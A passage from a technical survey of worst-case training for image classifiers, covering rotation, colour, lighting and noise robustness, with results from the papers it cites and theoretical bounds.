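Yang and colleagues chose λ using accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates the penalties' results. The bias is probably small, because the penalties helped over a wide range of λ. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 2 points for worst-of-10 training and 1.3 points with a penalty, so the coarser grid doesn't explain the improvement.

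### More copies and gradient search

Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst copy would improve training further. Yang and colleagues trained with different numbers of copies on CIFAR-10, using the KL penalty and the usual loss on the original pictures. Accuracy under grid search rose from 73.4 percent with one copy to 77.3 percent with ten, but only to 77.5 percent with twenty, which took about three times as long to train as ten.

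The result for gradient search was more surprising, because it is a weak attack on rotations and shifts. Yang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 network by using five gradient steps from a random starting point to choose training copies. With a KL penalty on those copies, accuracy under grid search reached 78.9 percent. With a penalty on squared score differences, gradient search gave 77.8 percent and worst-of-10 gave 75.9 percent. The two methods took about the same computing time.

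Without a penalty, training with gradient search lost its advantage over worst-of-10. It scored 69.7 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.2 for worst-of-10, and 87.3 percent on SVHN, compared with 90.4. Gradient search also remained a poor test of robustness, since the CIFAR-10 network that scored 69.7 percent under grid search scored 89.9 percent under a gradient attack.

Training can tolerate a search that often misses the worst copy because it repeats the search each time it revisits a picture. Yang and colleagues made 80,000 updates with 64 pictures each, so they used each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures about 100 times, with a new random start each time. In testing, by contrast, if an attack with only one start misses the failure, the picture counts as robust. The penalty may also make imperfect copies more useful. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a copy,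 the usual loss is only 0.01 and changes the network very little. But the copy's scores may still differ a lot from the original's, and the penalty acts on that difference.

### Comparison with equivariant networks

Yang and colleagues also tested G-ResNet44, an equivariant network whose layers handle quarter turns, mirror images and shifts. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under grid search was 16.9 percent with ordinary training and 71.6 percent with random rotations added to training. The ordinary network reached 73.2 percent when trained with random augmentation and the KL penalty. On SVHN, the ordinary network trained the same way reached 90.9 percent, while three equivariant or alignment-based designs trained with random rotations scored between 79.3 and 84.9 percent.

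G-ResNet44 had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 93.1 percent compared with 89.5. Also, only the ordinary network was trained with the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how well the special designs would do with the same training.

In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary 34-layer network and a rotation-equivariant one on the worst of five rotations between 0 and 60 degrees, with a squared ℓ2 penalty. On CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 60 degrees either way, this training raised the ordinary network's average accuracy from 45.4 to 71.1 percent and the equivariant network's from 38.5 to 73.8 percent. The training method made much more difference than the network design, although the equivariant network with this training was the most accurate. These figures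 are averages over angles, so they don't show which network had the higher worst-case accuracy.

### Later comparisons

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a larger network. Accuracy under grid search was 67.7 percent with random augmentation and 73.9 percent with worst-of-10 training. This 6-point advantage is smaller than the 10 points in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. Neither method reduced clean accuracy, which was 94.6 percent with ordinary training, 95.1 with random augmentation and 95.0 with worst-of-10.

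They then added 500,000 unlabelled pictures and used an ordinarily trained network to guess the labels. Accuracy under grid search rose to 70.9 percent with random augmentation and 75.1 percent with worst-of-10, and clean accuracy rose to 95.8 percent for both. The extra data helped both methods but didn't remove the difference under grid search.

More recently, Nugent and Deng compared worst-case training with random sampling in computer-generated scenes, where the network had to estimate surface angles, outline chairs or locate a person's joints. Their method runs several searches at once. Each search draws scenes from its own bell-shaped distribution over the scene parameters and moves that distribution towards scenes with high error. The network trains on every scene drawn, plus some random ones, so little computation is wasted. The method periodically restarts searches that have found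 only easy scenes or have drifted close to another search.

Averaged over the tasks, Nugent and Deng's method reduced the worst-case error that a strong attack could find by a factor of 2.11 compared with uniform random sampling. Its active search also beat two methods that draw scenes at random but give the difficult ones more weight. The best alternative on each task had 1.75 times the worst-case error of Nugent and Deng's method. However, none of the tasks was whole-image classification.

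*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) penalizes a network when a geometric transformation changes which parts of the picture influence its answer. For ConvNeXt-B, a modern ImageNet network, average accuracy on transformed pictures rose by only 0.33 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.30. Accuracy improved for scaled and warped pictures but fell slightly for rotated and cropped ones. The study measured average accuracy, which usually has less room to improve than worst-case accuracy.

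### When robustness need not cost clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the most robust classifier is also the most accurate one on unaltered pictures. They divide all pictures into transformation sets. Each set contains the versions of one scene that occur in the data, such as the same house number at slightly different angles, and every picture belongs to exactly one set. Write G(x) for the set that contains x. The ordinary and worst-case losses, averaged over the whole population of pictures, are

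$$L_{\text{ord}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in G(X)} L(f(x'), Y)\Big]$$

The first theorem is about invariant classifiers, meaning those that give the same output for every picture in a set. If the network can represent every such classifier, every classifier with the lowest worst-case loss is invariant. Minimizing the ordinary loss among invariant classifiers also gives the lowest worst-case loss.

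The proof replaces varying outputs with a constant one. Suppose a set contains an upright and a tilted photograph of the same dog, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Each can be transformed into the other, so both have a worst-case loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If the classifier gave the first output on both, the worst-case loss would fall to 0.11. When labels are uncertain, the same argument works because the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. The proof requires that no two different outputs always have the same loss, because a classifier could otherwise switch between them without becoming less robust.

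The second theorem adds the condition that the label doesn't depend on which picture in the set appears. The classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then also has the lowest ordinary loss. Any classifier can be made invariant by giving every picture in a set the classifier's output on the picture where its expected loss is lowest. This can't raise the ordinary loss, because the labels have the same distribution throughout the set. An invariant classifier has equal ordinary and worst-case losses, and the worst-case loss can never be below the ordinary loss, so the two have the same minimum.

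Conversely, if every picture in a set occurs in the data and different outputs always have different losses, any classifier with the lowest ordinary loss must be invariant.

### How realistic the conditions are

Unlike the sets in the theorems, the sets of transformed images in the experiments overlap. With a rotation limit of 30 degrees, an upright picture can be turned to any angle from −30 to 30, and a copy tilted by 40 degrees to any angle from 10 to 70, so both sets contain the angles from 10 to 30. A classifier required to give the same output throughout each set would therefore have to give the same output across both. If a 6 could appear at any angle, six steps of 30 degrees would turn it into a 9, and the classifier would have to give both digits the same output.

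Yang and colleagues deal with this by treating the search range as an outer limit. Suppose real pictures of an object are tilted by at most 15 degrees in either direction. The search must allow rotations of up to 30 degrees to turn a picture from one extreme to the other. But it can then rotate a picture tilted by 15 degrees to 45 degrees, which never occurs in the data. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the theorem's loss instead of the loss itself.

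The theorems also assume that a digital picture determines the underlying scene. Interpolation can break this assumption, since a half-pixel shift turns fine stripes into the same uniform grey as a blank wall. The condition on labels is easier to meet, because a house number tilted by less than 30 degrees still shows the same digit. A larger rotation, or a shift that removes an important part of the image, could change the correct label.

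SVHN fits the theory fairly well. House numbers appear at many angles in ordinary photographs, so learning to handle tilt should help on the normal test pictures. Clean accuracy did rise, from 95.5 percent with ordinary training to 96.0 with worst-of-10 and 96.5 with the ℓ2 penalty. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.1 percent to 91.8 and 90.5 with the same two methods. Objects in those photographs are probably upright more often, so handling large tilts helps less on the normal test.

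Clean accuracy can fall much more when the rotations are wider. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with rotations of up to 60 degrees, clean accuracy was 88.5 percent without augmentation, 81.1 percent with it, and 78.1 percent with augmentation and a squared ℓ2 penalty. Worst-case accuracy over five angles was 15.3 percent without augmentation, 49.0 percent with it, and 51.1 percent with both. Adding the penalty to augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by about 2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.

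### Limited data can create a cost

Yang and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that with limited data, adding correctly labelled copies can worsen predictions on ordinary inputs, even if a perfect classifier exists.

They demonstrate this with a linear model that predicts a number from three input values. The true weights are (2, 0, 2), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 2. Many weights fit this example, and the ones with the smallest ℓ2 norm are (0, 0, 2). If the training data also includes an altered copy, (1, 1, 0), with the same correct answer, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 2).

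Adding the extra example, which is correct, reduces the error in the first weight from 2 to 1. But it also makes the model rely on the second input, which doesn't matter, so the second weight goes from correct to off by 1. If the three input values vary independently around zero, the average squared error changes from 4 times the average square of the first value to the sum of the average squares of the first two. If those averages are 1 and 5, the error rises from 4 to 6.

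The effect disappears when the data determine all the weights, or when the method's rule for choosing among solutions matches how errors in the weights affect its predictions. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that their method of guessing labels for unlabelled data avoids the effect in linear regression, assuming noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled examples. The gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra pictures is consistent with this result.

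### Why the theorem doesn't cover ℓ∞ balls

The proofs rely on all pictures in a set having the same possible alternatives. ℓ∞ balls don't meet this condition, because each ball is centred on its own picture, and neighbouring pictures have overlapping but different balls. With a limit of 8/255, any picture can be turned into any other in at most 32 steps, so a classifier that gave the same output throughout every ball would give the same output for all pictures.

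Clean and worst-case accuracy can conflict when the altered versions of different classes overlap. Suppose a picture consists of a single value, 0.45 for every cat and 0.55 for every dog, and the two are equally common. A classifier that separates them at 0.5 has perfect clean accuracy. But if an attacker can change the value by 0.1, they can turn a cat picture into a dog picture and vice versa, so this classifier's worst-case accuracy is zero. Always answering "cat" gives 50 percent on both measures, and no classifier can have a higher worst-case accuracy.

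Researchers dispute whether such conflicts explain the loss of clean accuracy in ℓ∞ training. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that small pixel changes don't alter what people see, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that limited data causes the loss. However, people misread some adversarial images at the usual limit on pixel changes, so part of the conflict may remain even with unlimited data.

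### How much data the worst case needs

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, calculated how many training examples are enough to learn under a known collection of transformations. Their measure of success is the error under the single worst transformation:

$$\max_{T}\ \Pr\big[h(T(X)) \neq Y\big]$$

Here h is a classifier with two possible labels, and the attacker has to choose one transformation T for all pictures. Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker choose a different one for each picture, which is harder to resist. Suppose a classifier gets each picture wrong at exactly one of ten angles, with the errors spread evenly over the angles. It is 90 percent accurate at any fixed angle, but an attacker who can choose the angle separately for each picture reduces its accuracy to zero.

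The bound depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of pictures that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Let H be the family of classifiers, and let H∘T be the family that first applies an allowed transformation and then a classifier from H. To get within ε of the best possible error with probability at least 1 − δ, a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H \circ T) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

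is enough. Halving ε therefore multiplies the first part of the requirement by four. Some transformations make learning much harder. Montasser and colleagues construct cases in which H has a VC dimension of 1 but H∘T has one as large as desired, and any method that has to output a classifier from H then needs correspondingly many examples.

For a finite list of transformations, the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to that of H plus the logarithm of the list's length. The grid search has 775 combinations, and the natural logarithm of 775 is only 6.7. Linear transformations may not increase the VC dimension at all. These include rotations and shifts, provided the interpolation rule is fixed and empty pixels are filled with black. If a network first multiplies the picture by a matrix W, then transforming the picture by a matrix T beforehand is the same as replacing W with WT. When W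 can be any matrix, the network family already includes the network that uses WT. The argument applies less directly to convolutional networks, whose first layer allows only certain matrices.

These bounds are too loose to predict the accuracy of large networks, which often have more parameters than training pictures, but they do clarify when random augmentation is enough. If some classifier in H makes no errors under any transformation, fitting all the transformed copies together will find a good one. Otherwise, augmentation minimizes the average error, which can leave a high error under one transformation. Suppose one classifier makes no errors under nine transformations but is wrong half the time under a tenth, while another is wrong 10 percent of the time under all ten. Augmentation selects the first, which has the lower average error (5 percent versus 10), while worst-case training selects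 the second, which has the lower maximum error (10 percent versus 50).

Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm for the second goal. It trains a classifier, gives more weight to the transformations on which that classifier did badly, and repeats. It then chooses at random among all the classifiers it has trained. The guarantee requires 8 ln|T|/ε² rounds, where |T| is the number of transformations. For 775 transformations and ε = 0.1, that is more than 5,300 complete training runs, far too many for a large network.

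Worst-case training can also be a poor choice if no classifier can achieve low error under one of the transformations. In another example from Montasser and colleagues, one classifier has errors of 1, 1 and 49 percent under three transformations, and a second has 49 percent under all three. Both have the same maximum error, so the worst-case objective does not favour the first. In such cases, they suggest maximizing the number of transformations with low error.

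*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, 2022) shows that plain augmentation can be inefficient even when some classifier fits all the transformed data. When none does, the best possible method has to distinguish original pictures from transformed copies, which plain augmentation doesn't do.

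## How does the method extend to colour and lighting?

Worst-case training works for colour once someone decides which recoloured versions of a picture should keep its label. The simplest choice is to shift every pixel's hue and saturation by the same amounts. Searching over such shifts reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 5.7 percent. Changes in weather or daylight have no simple formula, so researchers train a second network to generate them and look for the worst case among its outputs. The resulting robustness depends on how realistic those outputs are.

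### Shifting every hue

People tend to name objects by shape more than by colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, therefore looked for colour changes that fool a classifier but leave shapes intact. Their attack adds the same two amounts to the hue h and saturation s of every pixel and leaves the brightness b alone:

$$h' = (h + \delta_h) \bmod 360, \qquad s' = \min(1, \max(0,\ s + \delta_s)), \qquad b' = b$$

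Suppose a pixel from a red bus has red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). Its brightness is the largest value, 0.8. Its saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest values divided by the largest, or 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Its hue is 0 degrees. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns the pixel green, with values of (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). If the saturation also falls by 0.25, to 0.5, the smallest value becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the pixel is a paler green, (0.4, 0.8, 0.4).

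In both cases the green value has risen by 0.6, so the ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is at least 0.6. This is about 19 times the usual limit of 0.031, but the bus is still easy to recognise.

Brightness in this system is the largest of the red, green and blue values, so it doesn't match what people see. Pure yellow (1, 1, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 1) both have a brightness of 1, but a standard conversion to greyscale gives 0.89 for the yellow and 0.11 for the blue. A hue shift can therefore change the contrast between parts of a picture as well as their colours.

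The attack tries up to 1,000 random shifts in hue and saturation and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. The hue shift can take any value from the first try. The saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens steadily, so the search tends to find images with natural-looking saturation first.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the colour search |
|---|---|---|
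| Ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Training with random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first colour shift tried fooled the ordinary network on more than 14 percent of the pictures. PGD training on small pixel changes hardly helped, which is unsurprising because a hue shift goes so far outside the ℓ∞ ball. Random augmentation with colour shifts helped a lot but lowered clean accuracy by almost 4 points. Hosseini and Poovendran didn't try training on the worst shift, so their experiment doesn't show whether that would work even better, as it does for rotations.

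### One function for all the colours

A single hue shift can produce green skies and purple grass. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, wanted changes that people would barely notice. Their attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function f to the colour of every pixel:

$$x'_i = f(x_i), \qquad |f(c)_k - c_k| \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

Here c is any colour and k indexes its three coordinates. Pixels with the same colour always change in the same way, which preserves outlines and shading. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a uniform change is harder to notice than separate changes to each pixel, so they allow uniform changes to be larger. With red, green and blue coordinates, the limit is 0.1, about three times the usual ℓ∞ limit.

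They also used CIELUV, a colour system that separates lightness from the other two coordinates and spaces colours so that distances roughly match the differences people see. The limit in CIELUV is 0.06 of each coordinate's scale. In one example, the attack left bright green patches when it used red, green and blue coordinates, but the result looked more realistic with CIELUV.

The function f is a table that gives a new colour for each point on a grid of old colours. For a colour between grid points, the attack interpolates among the eight nearest. In a one-dimensional version, if the grid value 0.4 moves up by 0.04 and the grid value 0.5 moves up by 0.02, then 0.45 moves up by 0.03. The CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three values each, so the attack can adjust 49,152 numbers, more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. It still can't change each pixel separately, because similar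 colours share grid points. A penalty also discourages differences between the shifts at neighbouring grid points.

A gradient search works well with this many parameters. It reduces the sum of the penalty and the correct label's lead over the best alternative, and it cuts back any colour change that exceeds the limit. Laidlaw and Feizi ran the search for 100 steps in training and 300 in testing. Half the pictures in each training batch were original and half were altered.

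| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under recolouring (RGB) | Under recolouring (CIELUV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| CIELUV recolouring | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% |
| TRADES, another ℓ∞ method | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% |

Training on recoloured pictures raised accuracy under the CIELUV attack from 3.0 to 45.8 percent, but training on ℓ∞ changes alone raised it further. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness carries over because both attacks change pixel values without moving anything. The shorter search in training doesn't explain this result, since the ℓ∞ network was also ahead, by 55.4 to 50.2 percent, when the test used 100 steps. The benefit probably depends on the colour changes being small, because ℓ∞ training did almost nothing against Hosseini and Poovendran's unrestricted hue shifts.

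Removing colour doesn't defend against the CIELUV attack, which can still lighten and darken the image. A network that converted every picture to greyscale had an accuracy of 88.3 percent on clean images and 4.1 percent under the attack.

### When colour carries the label

A large hue shift can turn a red traffic light green. Suppose red, yellow and green lamps have hues of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and each picture shows a single lamp. If the perturbation set allows hue shifts of 30 degrees either way, a red lamp and a yellow lamp can both end up at 30 degrees, so no classifier can correctly label every allowed version of both lamps. A picture of the whole traffic light is easier to classify because the lamp's position also identifies it.

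The right limit therefore depends on the task, and it has to be very small for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Teo and colleagues' method already lets the allowed transformations depend on the label. ColorFool, a colour attack described in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), goes further and divides each picture into regions to find those sensitive to colour.

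Robots that pick out objects by colour face the same problem. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies models that turn camera pictures and instructions into movements, and warns that making them robust to lighting can leave them unable to tell colours apart. Its remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps hue fixed during training and varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness over wide ranges. A robot model trained this way succeeded 88.8 percent of the time under a spotlight attack on a task that depends on colour. With narrower ranges for brightness and saturation, success fell to 45.0 percent. Without an attack, none of the versions with fixed hue picked up an object of the wrong colour.

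Models can also rely on colour too much. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, classifies a picture by finding the label whose text matches it best. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of CLIP on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables, using web pictures found by searching for phrases such as "purple lemon". Accuracy fell from 81.0 percent on the standard test pictures to 51.3 percent on the unusually coloured ones. A yellow aubergine, for example, made the model more likely to answer "lemon". Some of the drop may have other causes, since web pictures of purple lemons probably differ from ordinary fruit photographs in more than colour.

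### Learning a change that has no formula

Nobody can write down a short formula that makes a sunny street snowy. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the formula with a generator G(x, δ), a network that takes a picture x and a few numbers δ and outputs the same scene under different conditions. Changing δ might turn a dusting of snow into a blizzard. Training then searches over δ:

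$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in D} L\big(w,\ G(x_i, \delta),\ y_i\big)$$

D is the set of allowed values of δ. Setting G(x, δ) = x + δ gives ordinary adversarial training, and making δ a rotation angle gives training on rotations.

The generator learns from two collections of unlabelled pictures, such as signs in sunshine and signs in snow, which don't have to show the same signs. Robey and colleagues used an existing design called MUNIT, which separates each picture into its content and a short code for its conditions. A decoder combines the content with a new code, while a second network learns to tell the results from real snowy pictures. Training the generator to make pictures that the second network mistakes for real ones makes them more realistic. The code has two to eight numbers, each between −1 and 1.

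Robey and colleagues compared three ways of choosing δ: random draws, the worst of several draws, and gradient search. All three also trained on the original pictures. The tests used real or simulated pictures of the new conditions, for which the classifier had seen no labels:

| Change in conditions | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ PGD training | Random draws | Worst of several draws | Gradient search |
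|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| German traffic signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Traffic signs, clear to snowy | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Average over all seven changes tested | 49.0% | 48.1% | 68.5% | 69.4% | 64.2% |

The generator made a difference of about 20 points on average, while the search for the worst case made very little. Part of the gain comes from the unlabelled pictures of the new conditions, which ordinary training didn't use. But ADDA, an older method that does use them, averaged only 34.1 percent.

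The benefit from searching may be small because the algorithm chooses among draws for a whole batch at once. In the published pseudocode, each draw assigns a δ to every picture in the batch, and the algorithm keeps the draw with the highest total loss. High and low losses within a batch largely cancel out. With 64 pictures and independent losses, the best of ten draws raises the average loss by only about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if the algorithm chose separately for each picture. The tests also measured accuracy on typical pictures of each condition, where searching for the worst case helps less.

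### Learning from pairs of photographs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after a change. Their generator g is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses the difference between the two pictures into a list of numbers z, and g applies z to the first picture to reproduce the second. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. After rescaling, the perturbation set is everything that g produces from a ball of codes:

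$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

PGD can search this ball the same way it searches an ordinary ℓ2 ball of pixel changes. Wong and Kolter choose ε just large enough for the ball to include the codes of all pairs in a separate validation set.

The lighting experiment used about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The ball had a radius of 17, and the median distance of real lighting changes within it was 7.35.

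| Training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Worst case, radius 7.35 | Worst case, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs under varied lighting | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random outputs of g | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst outputs of g found by PGD | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Worst-case training beat training on real photographs by 8.3 points at the full radius, but by only 1.4 points at the median radius. When tested on real photographs, worst-case training was 3.5 points behind.

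Wong and Kolter repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion. At a radius that covers three quarters of the real distortions, accuracy was 17.8 percent after training on the distorted pictures, 43.4 percent after training on random outputs of g, and 55.6 percent after training on the worst outputs. Accuracy on undistorted pictures was 94.6 percent with worst-case training and 95.2 percent with ordinary training.

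### How faithful is the generator?

A classifier trained this way is robust only to changes that the generator can produce. If the generator never makes long evening shadows, the search can't find them. The generator can also change an image too much, hiding or altering the object so that the classifier is trained to predict a label that no longer fits.

Wong and Kolter check whether the ball leaves out real changes by searching it for the closest match to a real photograph of the same scene. On 30 scenes that the generator had never seen, the average squared error was 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.08 per value, so the match is good but far from exact. They also prove that a well-trained autoencoder of this kind contains close matches to the real changes. The proof doesn't rule out unrealistic changes as well, and at the full radius the search began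 to cover objects with dark shadows. Some of the 8.3-point advantage therefore comes from pictures that real lighting may never produce.

Their worst-case scores are also weak evidence because the same generator supplies both the training and the test pictures. Results on real changes avoid this circularity. On three distortions absent from training, including one that alters saturation, the CIFAR-10 network reached 89.9 percent after worst-case training, 89.6 percent after training on random outputs of the generator g, and 85.0 percent after training directly on the twelve known distortions. The generator helped with unfamiliar changes, but searching for its worst outputs added only 0.3 percentage points.

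Robey and colleagues tested how a generator's quality affects the classifier by saving copies of one generator during its training. The copy saved after ten steps produced noise, and a classifier trained with it did about as well as an ordinary one. Classifiers trained with later copies were more accurate, up to 4,000 steps. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a learned generator will reflect natural conditions accurately.

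The method's benefits can extend somewhat beyond its training data. One generator learned to add mild haze to traffic signs. Classifiers trained with it scored 70.1 percent in the heaviest haze, compared with 47.5 percent for ordinary training on labelled pictures that included mild haze. For faded colours, the figures were 89.4 and 78.8 percent. A generator that had learned to darken German traffic signs also raised accuracy in dim light on a different collection of signs, from 47.6 to 73.0 percent.

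### Relighting attacks on vision-language models

More recent attacks use generators that can relight almost any photograph. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, place three imaginary lamps in a picture. Lamp i has a position pᵢ, an intensity Iᵢ and a radius rᵢ, and the total light at point q is

$$F(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q - p_i\|_2^2}{2 r_i^2}\right)$$

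A lamp of intensity 0.8 contributes 0.8 at its centre and about 0.49 one radius away. IC-Light, an image generator built for relighting, then redraws the photograph to match. The attack has only twelve parameters, but IC-Light doesn't supply usable gradients. Liu and colleagues therefore use an evolutionary search, which draws 20 lighting arrangements at a time and moves towards the most damaging ones for up to 200 rounds. Penalties discourage visible distortion and keep the lamps apart.

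They tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs of everyday objects:

| Model | Original photographs | Random relighting | Worst relighting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

The largest model, EVA-CLIP, was the most robust. The relit pictures also caused errors in models that the search hadn't targeted. LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about pictures, was correct 64 percent of the time on the originals, 50 percent after random relighting and 43 percent on pictures relit to fool the CLIP model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

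The relit pictures don't look entirely natural. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it gave the originals an average of 3.65 on a four-point scale and the worst relit pictures between 2.11 and 2.17. Random relighting alone lowered the scores to between 2.24 and 2.56, so most of the loss comes from the redrawing rather than the search. Some of the errors may therefore be due to IC-Light changing details that real lighting would not change.

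*Light as Deception* (2025) also relights pictures with IC-Light, adjusting both the lighting image and its parameters. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) designs lighting that an attacker could set up in a real scene, so no generator has to redraw the object.

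## Does worst-case training help against noise?

Training against worst-case noise makes classifiers more accurate on noisy images, sometimes slightly more so than training on random noise does. For a wider range of problems, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, varied random augmentation provides most of the benefit, and adding a worst-case search usually helps a little more. The leading networks in recent comparisons were trained on very large image collections.

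### Random and worst-case noise of the same size

Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ changes each of a picture's n values by a random amount whose square averages σ², so the ℓ2 norm of the noise is close to σ√n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst noise of length σ√n lowers the score by σ√n‖w‖₂, as in the support vector machine formula. Random noise typically changes the score by only about σ‖w‖₂, which is 388 times less.

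Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to calculate how close the nearest error must be. Let d be the distance from the picture to the flat boundary. Noise causes an error when it moves the picture more than d in the direction of the boundary. Movement in any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. The error rate μ is therefore

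$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below t. For μ = 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical noisy copy is 39 away, about 167 times as far. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by less than a sixth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

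| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

A classifier that correctly labels 99 percent of noisy copies of a picture can still have an adversarial example very close to the original. Moving the decision boundary to a distance of 1 would require an error rate on noisy copies of about one in 10²³.

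Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. The flat-boundary calculation offers a simpler explanation. The region of errors can be very large and begin close to the picture, but random noise rarely pushes the picture into it because the noise moves the picture almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

### Where the flat-boundary assumption breaks

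Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1 percent error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts.

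The boundary can also be much closer than the formula suggests. When Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1 percent of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.25. A search for that label found one at 0.19, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A thin region of errors can be very close to a picture and still be so small that random noise almost never lands in it.

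Conversely, a boundary can curve around a picture. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every version of a CIFAR-10 picture within a distance of 5 from the original and mislabels every version beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically has a length of 5.54, so it nearly always causes an error, although no small change does. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network partly resembles this case, because it resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but was no better in noise.

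A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, so it doesn't limit the distance from the original picture. (Randomized smoothing, which proves robustness by voting over noisy copies, relies on similar geometry.)

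Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences in Gaussian noise. These defences had seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to an attacker. None of them improved accuracy in the noise, so this test, which takes little compute, could have exposed the problem.

### ImageNet-C and its scoring

Cameras and weather degrade pictures in many ways besides noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of degradation, called corruptions, to ImageNet's validation pictures:

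- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
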